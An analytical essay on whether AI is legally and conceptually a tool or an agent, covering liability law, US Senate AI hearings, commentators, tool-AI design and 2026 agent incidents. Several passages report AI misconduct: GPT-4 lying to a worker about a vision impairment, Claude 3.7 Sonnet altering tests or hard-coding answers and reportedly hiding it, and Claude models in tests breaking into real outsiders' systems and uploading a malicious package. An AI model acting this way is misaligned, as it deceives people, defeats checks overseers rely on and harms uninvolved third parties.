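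The guidance remained in place in late 2026, but it does not bind the courts. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on an alert from the US law firm Nixon Peabody, notes that judges had yet to rule on the approach. The underlying rule is firmer, because a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human being can be an inventor. The lawyers expect defendants in patent cases to argue that an invention had no human inventor, and they warn that one such claim could invalidate a whole patent. They advise companies to keep the prompts their staff use. A system looks like a tool following instructions if it is given the genetic data of particular cancer patients and precise criteria for what to find, but not if it is asked for any possible treatment, unless someone later does creative work in selecting or testing the results.

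### State laws against AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, which the European Parliament once asked the Commission to consider. Idaho has had such a law since 2022, North Dakota since 2023 and Utah since 2024. These laws are broad. Utah's, for example, bars government bodies from recognising legal personhood in AI, land, bodies of water, plants and animals. Much of that list comes from a separate dispute over whether rivers and ecosystems should have rights, so the laws are weak evidence that legislators had studied AI and concluded that it is a tool.

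Denying AI systems personhood means that a victim can't sue the machine, but it doesn't determine whether the developer, the owner or the user should pay. Ohio's House Bill 469, as Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced it in 2025, addressed both points. It declared AI systems nonsentient, barred them from marrying, owning property or managing companies, and made the people behind them responsible for the harm the systems cause.

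### Who answers when AI causes harm

Part of the case for describing AI as a tool in law is therefore that it is stricter, because if a machine can never be responsible, somebody else always has to be. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, applies this reasoning to the wording of statutes. A law that says "AI makes a decision" doesn't distinguish between the system producing an output and an institution choosing to act on it. People also selected the training data, the objective and the threshold that produced the output. A company looks less responsible when it can say its system "decided" than when it is described as having configured, tested and deployed a product with known limits.

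Human-like verbs also make rules harder to apply. An official who buys a system that can "see an apple" has nothing to test unless the contract specifies the image conditions, the required accuracy and the tolerable error rate. Brookings recommends that legislators use "detect", "classify", "score" or "rank" for what a system does and keep "decide" for human or institutional acts with legal effects. A statute could name the contractor that runs a face-matching program, the developer that trained it and the threshold for a match, instead of using the phrase "AI verifies identity".

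This is good drafting advice, though the European texts suggest that the verb matters less than who has the duty. The AI Act includes "decisions" among a system's outputs, and the code of practice lists power-seeking as a risk, yet both leave companies with the work and the blame. Loose verbs do the most harm in a law that names no responsible party. Psychologists have run experiments to test whether such verbs also lead ordinary people to blame companies less.

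The tool model has more difficulty when no person chose the harmful act. For example, the hospital program that ranks emergency patients might keep learning from local records and start ranking young women with chest pain too low. The developer may have tested it properly, the hospital may have followed the instructions, and the nurses may have had no reason to doubt the list. With an ordinary tool, a victim looks for the person who misused it or made it badly, but here everyone may have behaved reasonably. The European Parliament argued in 2017 that if liability depends on finding someone who could have foreseen and prevented the harm, insisting that AI is a tool may leave the victim with nobody to sue. Brookings is right that people choose the data and the objectives, but that doesn't mean they choose, or can even predict, what the system later does.

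The reply succeeds against rules that depend on fault, but the law can also make someone pay without fault, so the machine need not become a legal person. In many countries a dog's owner must pay for a bite that the owner neither ordered nor expected, even though nobody thinks of a dog as a tool. The 2017 resolution itself discussed strict liability and compulsory insurance like that for drivers. It also proposed that the more a robot can learn, and the longer its training, the more responsibility its trainer should bear.

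EU law has since moved in this direction. A new product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale, and they may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Someone harmed by the hospital program would still have to persuade a court that it was defective, but would not have to show that anyone had been careless. In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion directive for claims that depend on carelessness, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025, so national rules still govern those claims.

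Compensation works when a company or its insurer can cover the losses, as with an injured patient. But a model that nobody could shut down might do more damage than any company could pay for, and then only duties that apply before release would help.

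## The US Senate hearings on AI

Congress held its first hearing devoted entirely to AI in November 2016. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired it, said that Americans were "on the verge of a new technological revolution", his office reported in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. The witnesses included scientists from Microsoft and NASA, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016). Greg Brockman appeared for OpenAI, then a non-profit research company. In written testimony, he called the hearing "an important first opportunity" for senators to understand what AI might do to the country.

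By the time the Senate returned to AI in earnest, millions of people were using OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings called "Oversight of AI" between May 2023 and September 2024. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Blumenthal opened the first hearing by playing a short speech in what sounded like his own voice, then told the room that software had cloned his voice and ChatGPT had written the words.

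### "A tool, not a creature"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified at that first hearing, on 16 May 2023. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman might have had unemployment in mind, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman's answer in the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), was about jobs. He said it was important to think of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as "a tool, not a creature", and one that people have "a great deal of control over". He added that GPT-4 was good at tasks, not whole jobs, though he expected it to eliminate some jobs and create better ones.

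Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was, and doubted that it was unemployment. Altman then said he feared that his industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He had made his remark about tools in reply to the worry about jobs, and he did not use it to dismiss this larger one. According to Fox News, he told reporters afterwards that people should keep calling AI a tool because it is "so tempting to anthropomorphize" it.

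In the same session, Altman asked Congress to regulate companies like his. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness to name two or three reforms they would make as king or queen for a day. Altman wanted a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also wanted models to pass safety tests before release and independent experts to audit them. One test would check whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild" (copy itself and escape from its maker's computers). Proposing such a test is hard to reconcile with describing AI as a tool that people have a great deal of control over.

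Altman could call GPT-4 a tool and still support licensing because the two positions concerned different systems. When Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, remarked that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without a licensing scheme, he agreed that licensing was not for "what these models are capable of today". He wanted it for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most or all mental work. The threshold could depend on how much computing power a company uses to train a model, but Altman preferred to base it on what the model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He also wanted lighter rules for small companies and open-source projects. His description of GPT-4 as a tool was therefore about one model in 2023 and implied nothing about later ones. Licensing only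 more capable models also suited OpenAI, whose existing products would apparently have needed no licence.

Altman also used the word "tool" when asked how courts should divide liability. He said that companies bear much of the responsibility for the tools they release, "but tool users do, as well", which shifts some of the blame away from the manufacturer. Later, Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked about police who might seek a search warrant because an AI had predicted a crime. Altman described AI systems by saying that "these are tools that humans use to make human judgments", then said that people must not give up that judgment.

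### One word, for and against a new agency

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, made the clearest policy argument based on the word "tool". "At its core, AI is just a tool, and tools can serve different purposes," she told the subcommittee. She argued that Congress should therefore regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She wanted the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and compulsory assessments of a system's effects. When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the country needed an agency for AI, she said, "I don't think so", because existing regulators could do much of the work. But after Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, compared AI to cars, which several federal agencies regulate, she agreed that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency.

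Hirono agreed with Montgomery that AI is a tool but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. She called it "a game-changing tool" and said Congress had to "get the regulation of this tool right". She objected that the same program can write a joke or help somebody commit election fraud, so a regulator who looks only at uses can't easily separate the two. I think Hirono had the better argument for general-purpose models, because the company that releases a chatbot does not know what its customers will do with it. Montgomery's approach works better for software with a single purpose, such as a program that screens job applicants.

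Graham called AI a tool while arguing for regulation, although the remark sounds like an objection to regulation in isolation. Altman was explaining that he supported an agency because the technology had downsides when Graham interrupted, "But it's a tool." Graham went on to say that people can sue the maker of a faulty ladder and that ladders have to meet standards. He then proposed an agency that could put an AI company out of business by withdrawing its licence. The ladder comparison supports liability and standards but not licensing, since nobody needs a licence to make a ladder. Graham's other comparison, with nuclear power plants, supports licensing.

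### Testimony about losing control

The second hearing, on 25 July 2023, dealt directly with AI that people might be unable to control. In the transcript, also part of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) series, Blumenthal begins by saying that the word he kept hearing from people in Connecticut was "scary". He could tell them about cures for diseases, but the image of a device "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating" held their attention. He wanted a new agency to fund research into countermeasures, for example against a system that resists being switched off.

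The three witnesses gave reasons to worry about AI. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the senators that he had spent the past decade on the problem of how people can "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". He also argued that AI is harder to understand and control than other powerful technologies. In an opening statement that the Center for Human-Compatible AI published as *AI Regulation* (2023), he said the field's stated goal was AGI, which he defined as machines that equal or surpass people "in every relevant dimension".

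Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, wrote that he and other leading researchers had revised their estimates of when AI would reach human-level ability, which they had once thought was decades or even centuries away. "The shorter timeline is more worrisome," he said at the hearing, according to the Press Herald.

Russell worried about keeping power over future AI "entities", a concern people don't have about ordinary tools. He disagreed with describing future AI as a tool, but he shared the ideal of people who say that AI must remain one, because he also wanted humans to stay in control permanently.

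The third witness, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sorted the risks by when they might arrive. The most distant came from models that might threaten humanity "as they become truly autonomous". He spent his opening statement on a nearer danger that he considered the most urgent. He thought that in as little as two years, AI could help many more people to misuse biology. Like the misuse risks in the EU's code of practice, this danger didn't depend on AI having aims of its own. Nor did Hawley's "true nightmare", a world in which two or three corporations control AI and become governments in their own right.

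### "Science fiction, not reality"

William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, gave the most confident version of the tool framing at the third hearing, on 12 September 2023. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), he calls uncontrollable AGI "science fiction, not reality". He argued that AI is a computer program that turns an input into an output, and that it can do no harm unless somebody connects that output to something harmful. People would therefore, he said, "always decide how much decision-making power to cede to AI models". For any critical application, he would keep a human between the program's output and its effects.

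Dally's argument shows that people could stay in control if everyone who deploys AI is careful, but it gives no reason to expect that everyone will be. Marcus had already told the subcommittee about Auto-GPT, software that let a language model access the internet and write source code. Someone outside OpenAI built it within weeks of the company releasing plug-ins for ChatGPT. Human review also works only if the reviewer can recognise a harmful output, which is harder when the output is thousands of lines of code.

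Blumenthal answered that "science fiction has a way of coming true". He had understood Dally to mean that autonomous AI was fictional. Dally corrected him, saying that people already used autonomous vehicles and that only AI beyond human control was fiction. Dally thus distinguished autonomy from loss of control, whereas people who call AI a tool usually deny both.

He accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors could need stricter licences, and he thought the law could effectively regulate how people use and deploy models. But he objected to rules on creating models, because developers could move to other countries and even a very large model fits on a USB drive. These objections would apply equally to a model with aims of its own. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that train models, so it had a commercial reason to prefer rules on use and deployment.

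Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, used the same phrase to argue for more regulation. Dally had said that people are in control of AI, but Smith urged Congress to "keep AI under the control of people" and to make sure that the threats people feared "remain part of science fiction". He proposed safety brakes for any AI that runs critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid, a water supply or a country's self-driving cars. They would work like the circuit breaker in a house, which cuts off the current when something goes wrong. Smith also supported an independent agency and licences for the most advanced models. A company would have to get a new model certified before releasing it, as Boeing does with a new aircraft.

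Later in the hearing, Smith argued against a restriction on a Microsoft product by calling it a tool. Hawley asked him to raise the minimum age for the company's chatbot, Bing Chat, which Hawley believed was 13. Smith replied that he did not want to stop an eighth-grader from using "this tool that will help them learn algebra". Hawley called the chatbot a robot that "could be telling you to do any number of things", and reminded Smith that it had urged a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. Smith said that the journalist had spent two hours trying to break the system and that Microsoft had fixed the problem the next day. He did not commit to a higher age. This exchange comes closest of any in these hearings to the pattern that critics of tool framing expect, although Hawley was asking for a promise from a company, not a law.

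Kennedy also preferred the word "robot", but he described a robot with no will of its own. He wanted consumers to know when a robot had produced what they were seeing and who owned the robot, because "somebody had to goose the robot". He and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had introduced a bill to require both disclosures. Although Kennedy pictured AI as a humanoid machine, he still focused on the person behind it, as he might have done if he had called it a tool.

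Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, attacked the idea that there are "no bad AI systems, only bad AI users". He argued that no technology is neutral, citing face recognition, which gives power to whoever is watching. He used the word "tool" himself to make the danger clearer, saying that removing every bias from an AI system would only make it "a more effective tool" for powerful people to dominate others. Hartzog wanted the toughest rules of anyone on the panel, including bans on emotion recognition, predictive policing and biometric surveillance in public places. Blumenthal echoed Hartzog almost at once, telling the other witnesses that AI "is not neutral".

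Altman, Montgomery, Dally and Smith all framed AI as a tool in some way in 2023, and all four supported or accepted new rules. They disagreed about whether the rules should cover AI models or only their uses, and whether a new agency should enforce them.

### Why the transcripts can't show an effect on votes

Senators don't vote on bills at hearings like these. Days before the September session, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a law that would license companies developing high-risk AI, create an independent oversight body and make companies liable for harm. Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of the year, but Congress did not enact the framework in 2023, so there is no final vote that could show whether calling AI a tool had an effect.

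Even a vote would not have shown whether calling AI a tool changed how senators judged risk and regulation. Many senators had views before any witness spoke. In his opening statement in May, Blumenthal had already called for testing, disclosure, liability and bans on some uses. He had also talked to Altman privately, and Smith was due to speak to senators in a closed meeting the day after the September hearing. All the senators present heard the same testimony, so there was no comparison group.

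Blumenthal did become more supportive of creating an agency. In May he warned that companies would "run circles around" any new regulator that lacked enough money and scientific expertise. In July he said he had concluded that the country needed one. Between the two hearings he had spoken to frightened constituents and read testimony that mentioned human extinction. The transcripts do not show how much a phrase, rather than these other factors, influenced him.

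### A study of the whole series

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all six hearings, which contain 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach classified the witnesses by affiliation, marked passages that expressed a common belief about AI, and grouped the passages by theme. Three beliefs stood out: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI companies advance American values. According to Leach, industry witnesses expressed these beliefs and senators repeated them, often without the witnesses' caveats. For example, Altman had said that OpenAI's systems could not yet help to cure cancer, but in July Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

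Leach mentions tool framing only in the background to the study, not as one of the three themes, and there it supports opposite conclusions. Leach quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who argues that the term "AI" helps companies dodge accountability by making their products sound like "autonomous thinking entities" instead of tools that people make and use. But Leach also retells a case described by the political theorist Langdon Winner. After a mechanical tomato harvester eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs, an organisation representing Californian farm workers sued university officials for spending public money on developing it. Many people believed that machines were neutral tools, incapable of causing harm themselves, and so dismissed the workers as enemies of progress.

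Leach argues that the technology industry, which supplied most of the witnesses, led senators to treat strong limits on AI as impossible or un-American. The witness list supports this less well than the study's text implies. The text counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but the appendix lists 21 people and labels only eight simply as technology industry. Industry has a majority only if one also counts academics with industry ties and people who had left the companies. Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, names several people who had left, including William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, as witnesses at the final hearing, on "insiders' perspectives".

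Leach sorted the passages alone and reports neither a check against a second reader's sorting nor a count of how often each belief came up. Another reader might have interpreted some quotations differently. Leach cites Booker's remark that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle" as a sign that senators accepted AI as inevitable. In the transcript, Booker had just said it would be unacceptable for Congress to do nothing, and he went on to ask Marcus about setting up an agency. Leach also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider limiting the companies' power, although Altman had agreed with Graham that an agency should be able to shut a company down.

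The study is more convincing about a pause in development. Bengio and Russell had signed an open letter in 2023 asking AI companies to stop training more powerful models for at least six months, but Blumenthal told the July hearing that he didn't think a pause would happen. He compared AI to a gold rush. Here he did treat a decision by a few companies as something Congress could not prevent.

### The Commerce Committee in 2025

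In May 2025 Cruz, by then chair of the full Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* lists four technology executives as the witnesses: Altman, Smith, Lisa Su and Michael Intrator. Altman told Cruz that the United States was ahead of China, but not by much.

Two years after requesting a licensing agency, Altman was much less keen on regulation. He was asked about a far weaker proposal, to let the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology set standards for AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He later called for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Smith, who had asked for licences in 2023, said that the race with China would depend above all on "whose technology is most broadly adopted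 in the rest of the world".

Altman had already raised competition with China in 2023, when he warned that a badly designed agency might slow American companies while others caught up. It was the theme of the 2025 hearing, and witnesses tend to address what a committee asks about. Tool framing is a poor explanation for the change in his testimony, because he was already calling GPT-4 a tool when he asked Congress to license its successors.

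## Companies, critics and campaigners on whether AI is a tool

Altman called GPT-4 a tool in one remark during a long Senate hearing. Investors, historians and computer scientists have argued at length outside legislatures about whether AI is a tool. They disagree partly about what AI systems do and partly about what the word "agent" means.

### The case that AI is a tool

Three weeks after that hearing, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) on the website of his firm, a16z, which invests in AI companies. He described AI as a computer program that people own and control, "like any other technology". Because it is not alive, he argued, it has no goals and will not come to life and attack anyone "any more than your toaster will". The remaining danger, in his view, was that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments would misuse it, as people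 have misused tools since fire and rocks. He concluded that because the law already forbids nearly everything such people might do with AI, governments should enforce that law and use AI for defence.

The weakest step in the argument is from "not alive" to "no goals". A chess program isn't alive, yet it steers every game towards checkmate, and it can win whether or not it wants anything. The legal step also has a gap, because most serious crimes require intent. Criminal law can deal with a thief who uses AI to rob a bank, but it is less useful when an AI system causes harm that nobody intended. The comparison with a toaster also fits poorly with Andreessen's own prediction, in a passage about censorship, that AI would probably become "the control layer for everything in the world".

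Two years later, Margaryan (2025) also described AI as a tool, in *AI is not an agent*, an article for the Oxford Internet Institute. Margaryan defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and concludes that AI is a tool because machines currently can't do these things. Margaryan rejects the fear of AI as a competitor, and also the friendlier idea of AI as a collaborator, because collaborators must be capable of similar kinds of intention and responsibility. Andreessen wanted AI to spread through the economy as fast as possible, whereas Margaryan worries that people will come to depend on it and lose some of their autonomy.

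Margaryan defines an agent so strictly that a wasp would probably not qualify. Nobody would call a wasp a tool, so showing that AI is not an agent in this sense does not show that it is a tool. Margaryan also moves from description to prescription, calling AI an advanced tool that "should remain firmly under human control".

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), openly does the same. It presents its thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction and a prescription, and calls AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". The paper counts electricity as a "normal" technology too, so the term allows for major effects. Calling AI normal means that it will change society slowly, over decades, because an invention must still be turned into products and adopted. The legal journal Jotwell illustrates these stages with law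 firms. A new language model is an invention, a legal research product built on it is an innovation, and persuading firms to adopt the product is diffusion.

In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which leaves many chances to intervene. They add that the limits on an AI system's power mostly lie outside the system, and should, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design. They think people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of giving a system the aims its makers intend, and that such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

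This argument is stronger than Andreessen's or Margaryan's because it does not depend on what happens inside the machine. Even a system that pursues goals could remain a tool in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense if people controlled what it could reach. But the argument does depend on those limits holding.

### The case that AI is an agent

Margaryan was replying to Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*. Harari had told *The Daily Show* that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". He explained the difference at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He said that the person holding a knife decides whether to cut salad or commit murder, but AI is "a knife that can decide by itself", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

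Harari requires much less of an agent than Margaryan does. He told the same audience that there was "zero evidence that AIs can feel anything" and that AIs were obviously not persons. He calls them agents because they learn, change and make decisions on their own. He and Margaryan could therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether to call it an agent.

His definition raises the question of whether countries should let AI systems be legal persons. Some countries already treat companies, rivers or gods as legal persons, but human executives or trustees make the decisions. Harari expects AI systems to be able to manage a company's bank account and file its lawsuits without any such people. He urged political leaders to decide the question now, before other countries in effect decide it for them.

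Harari also claimed that AI agents had shown in recent years that they "can acquire the will to survive" and that they had learned to lie. The evidence for lying is good. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4 needed a worker's help to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. But it lied to complete a task that people had set. Evidence of a will to survive is harder to interpret, since a system might resist being switched off only because that would stop it from finishing its task.

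Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, safety researchers who believe that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity, make a more careful argument in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They begin by explaining that engineers train a model by adjusting a vast set of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. This process also rewards cheating that the scoring fails to catch. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, sometimes made a program pass its tests by having it return the expected answers, or by altering the tests. Some users reported that it also hid what it had done, though neither they nor Anthropic had asked for either behaviour.

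Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI system will not be a docile tool just because its engineers want it to be, and that training on harder tasks will make systems more driven. The cheating supports the first conclusion. It is weaker evidence for the second, because a model can learn to cheat when cheating scores well, without becoming more driven. Even a model that cheated in only one run out of every hundred would cheat 10,000 times in a million runs.

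### Tool AI as a design

Safety researchers have also used "tool" as a technical term for a kind of AI that someone could choose to build. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known proposal for one in 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky had helped found. The group was trying to find a way to give a superintelligent agent goals that would be safe for humanity. Karnofsky objected that it had neglected the possibility of a powerful AI that was not an agent.

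His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. It has no reason to trick the driver, because it is not trying to bring anything about. Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in the last step of a program:

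- **Tool:** calculate which action would best achieve a given aim, then show the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives.
- **Agent:** calculate which action would best achieve the aim, then carry it out.

Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculation from action in nearly all modern software, so they could run even a very capable AI as a tool. He expected such an AI to work this way normally. He argued that a tool would be far safer than an agent and might help people work out how to make agents safe. He distinguished his proposal from locking up a dangerous AI and asking it questions, because a tool would have no aims for its keepers to frustrate.

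One difficulty is that a summary might leave out a serious drawback, and someone who has followed a hundred good recommendations may not check the next one closely. Another, as *Tools want to become agents* points out, is that the best plan may be to let the AI act, because the AI is an unusually effective resource for the person asking. Karnofsky had also accepted, in a 2011 exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn, that someone could probably turn a tool into an agent by adding a loop that kept using its predictions to pursue a goal.

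### Why companies would build agents anyway

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016 and expanded since, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that people would turn tool AIs into agents, mostly under pressure from customers and competitors.

Part of the argument is about speed. If a person must approve each action, the whole process can never be faster than that person:

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ the share of the original time that the human step takes

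If human approval takes half the time a task needs, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. If approval takes a tenth of the time, the limit is a tenfold increase. As the AI gets faster, the human step makes up more of the remaining time, so the owner has more to gain by removing it. Branwen gives the example of high-frequency trading, in which a firm that waited for human approval would lose to one that didn't.

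Human approval may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves. Branwen writes that from about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, even misclicks. Most customers also want results rather than advice, as when people ask Google Maps for a route because they want to arrive somewhere.

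Branwen also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run will learn more efficiently. An agent can always decline to act and just give its answer, so the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool. This argument compares only performance, and a hospital that also considers the harm from accidents might still prefer the tool. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disaster could slow the move to agents.

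Language models support the economic argument better than the one about intelligence. They acquired most of their knowledge by predicting text in fixed collections, without acting on anything. But as Branwen would have expected, companies later made them better at reasoning and long tasks through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and is rewarded for success.

### From copilots to digital workers

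Product names changed as the products' abilities did. GitHub introduced Copilot in 2021 as an "AI pair programmer", and in March 2023 GitHub's owner, Microsoft, announced an office version as "your copilot for work". An aircraft's copilot works under a captain, and the early products likewise mostly offered code or text for a user to accept or reject, much as Karnofsky had imagined.

In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft built its 2025 developer conference around the "age of AI agents", and Elon Musk's xAI introduced its Grok 3 model with a similar slogan. By 2026 GitHub was using the name Copilot for an agent.

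Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, went furthest, saying in a speech in Washington in October 2025, "AI is not a tool. AI is work" (*NVIDIA at GTC October*). He had told a conference in 2024 that "AI learns not tools, but work" (Fierce Network, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says the AI revolution is looming*). At a trade show in January 2025 he predicted that agents would become a multi-trillion-dollar industry (Fortune, 2025), and in March he defined agentic AI as "an AI that has agency", able to reason, plan and use tools. In October he also described a future workforce of "humans and digital humans", in which companies would hire or license the digital workers and give them an orientation like other new staff (Ma, 2025).

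Huang's reasoning was commercial. In a summary of the speech, *NVIDIA GTC Washington, D.C. Keynote with CEO Jensen Huang*, he contrasts Excel, a tool that a person uses, with agents, which he describes as workers. A company that sells AI workers can compete for its customers' wage bills, which are much larger than the software budgets that sellers of tools compete for. Agents also increase demand for Nvidia's chips. According to BizTech (2025), Huang said in March 2025 that agents and reasoning had raised the need for computation to "easily 100 times more" than he had expected a year earlier.

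Huang and Harari both deny that AI is a tool, but Harari was warning people about AI and Huang was advertising it. Huang describes digital workers who have employers, and he does not suggest that they would disobey. Calling AI an agent can therefore be praise, and people who know the word "agent" mostly from advertisements may react to it differently from people who have heard Harari.

### The agents of 2026

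By late 2026 agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Yudkowsky and Soares had pointed to this trend in 2025, citing measurements by the research organisation METR that showed exponential growth in the length of tasks AI systems could complete. They argued that longer tasks require a system to take more initiative.

Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect people to be a bottleneck, because companies have to learn to use a new technology and reorganise their work around it. But by Branwen's reasoning, a bottleneck gives companies a stronger incentive to remove people from the remaining steps. RAND, an American research institute, has modelled the economic effects of two extremes. In its "Tool World", AI only assists people. In its "Agent World", AI does tasks without people, at least as well as they can, and can copy itself. The agents of 2026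 were somewhere between the two, since they worked alone for long periods but were still worse than people at some tasks.

Karnofsky was right that tool mode and agent mode can be separated. A coding agent is, roughly, a language model in a loop, in which the model writes a command and other software runs it and returns the result. A user can set the software to require approval before each command, which turns the agent back into something like a tool. But Karnofsky wrongly expected tool mode to be the normal one.

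Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents relevant to whether AI is a tool. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into outsiders' real systems. Their instructions described the exercise as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests.

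The models acted as agents in Harari's undemanding sense, but they showed no sign of the will to survive that he described, because they were pursuing the tasks they had been given. Someone who thinks AI is a tool can point out that people set the task, gave the models false information and made the mistake with the network, and that a test rocket that strays off its range is still a tool. But nobody had chosen these victims, and the models, unlike a rocket, could be given evidence that they had strayed.

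The incidents are a problem for Andreessen's reliance on laws against hacking, since nobody at Anthropic meant to break into those systems. They also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that control is not particularly hard, because a human error removed the separation from the internet, which is the kind of outside limit they recommend. But a properly isolated network would have prevented the intrusions whatever the models were inclined to do, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that such limits matter.

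In tool mode, Claude would have listed its commands and waited for approval. The testers might well have approved them, because they also believed that the targets were simulated. But a person who actually read the commands would have had a chance to notice the evidence that the models discounted.

### Demands for tools and demands for control

As agents spread, some campaigners called on governments to favor Karnofsky's design. In *Keep the Future Human*, published in March 2025, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and great intelligence in one system. He wanted governments to prevent that combination, partly by limiting the computing power that companies may use, and to encourage powerful "Tool AI" instead. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, can surpass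 any human at its task without being general or autonomous.

In October 2025 the institute organised a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which opens by praising "innovative AI tools". Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the work has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. They used the word "tool" for AI they were not trying to ban, whereas Andreessen had used it to argue that no ban was needed.

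Other people make the weaker demand that AI remain under human control. An agent could work independently and still meet this demand, just as an employee can work alone all day under a manager's control. People who insist that AI be a tool have to object to that independence, but those who ask only for control may accept it as long as a person can supervise the agent and stop it.

Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026, illustrates the weaker demand. THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement assumes that a model could work around rules, which a simple tool such as a hammer cannot do. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide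 development from 2027. In October its chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared advanced models to powerful company insiders who might make mistakes or be compromised, according to The Next Web. He wanted an authorised person always to be able to stop a model mid-task. Nadella thus described models as agents while calling for human control over them, and Microsoft continued to sell agents.

In a message to a conference in Rome in June 2025, Pope Leo XIV quoted his predecessor, Francis, who had called AI "above all else a tool". He spoke to AI scientists on 30 October 2026. Catholic World News reported that he warned against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, because this could obscure human responsibility, and that he wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human oversight. He thought that many of the ethical principles were already known, but that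 the world lacked institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. Harari is also worried about legal personhood, although he calls AI an agent.

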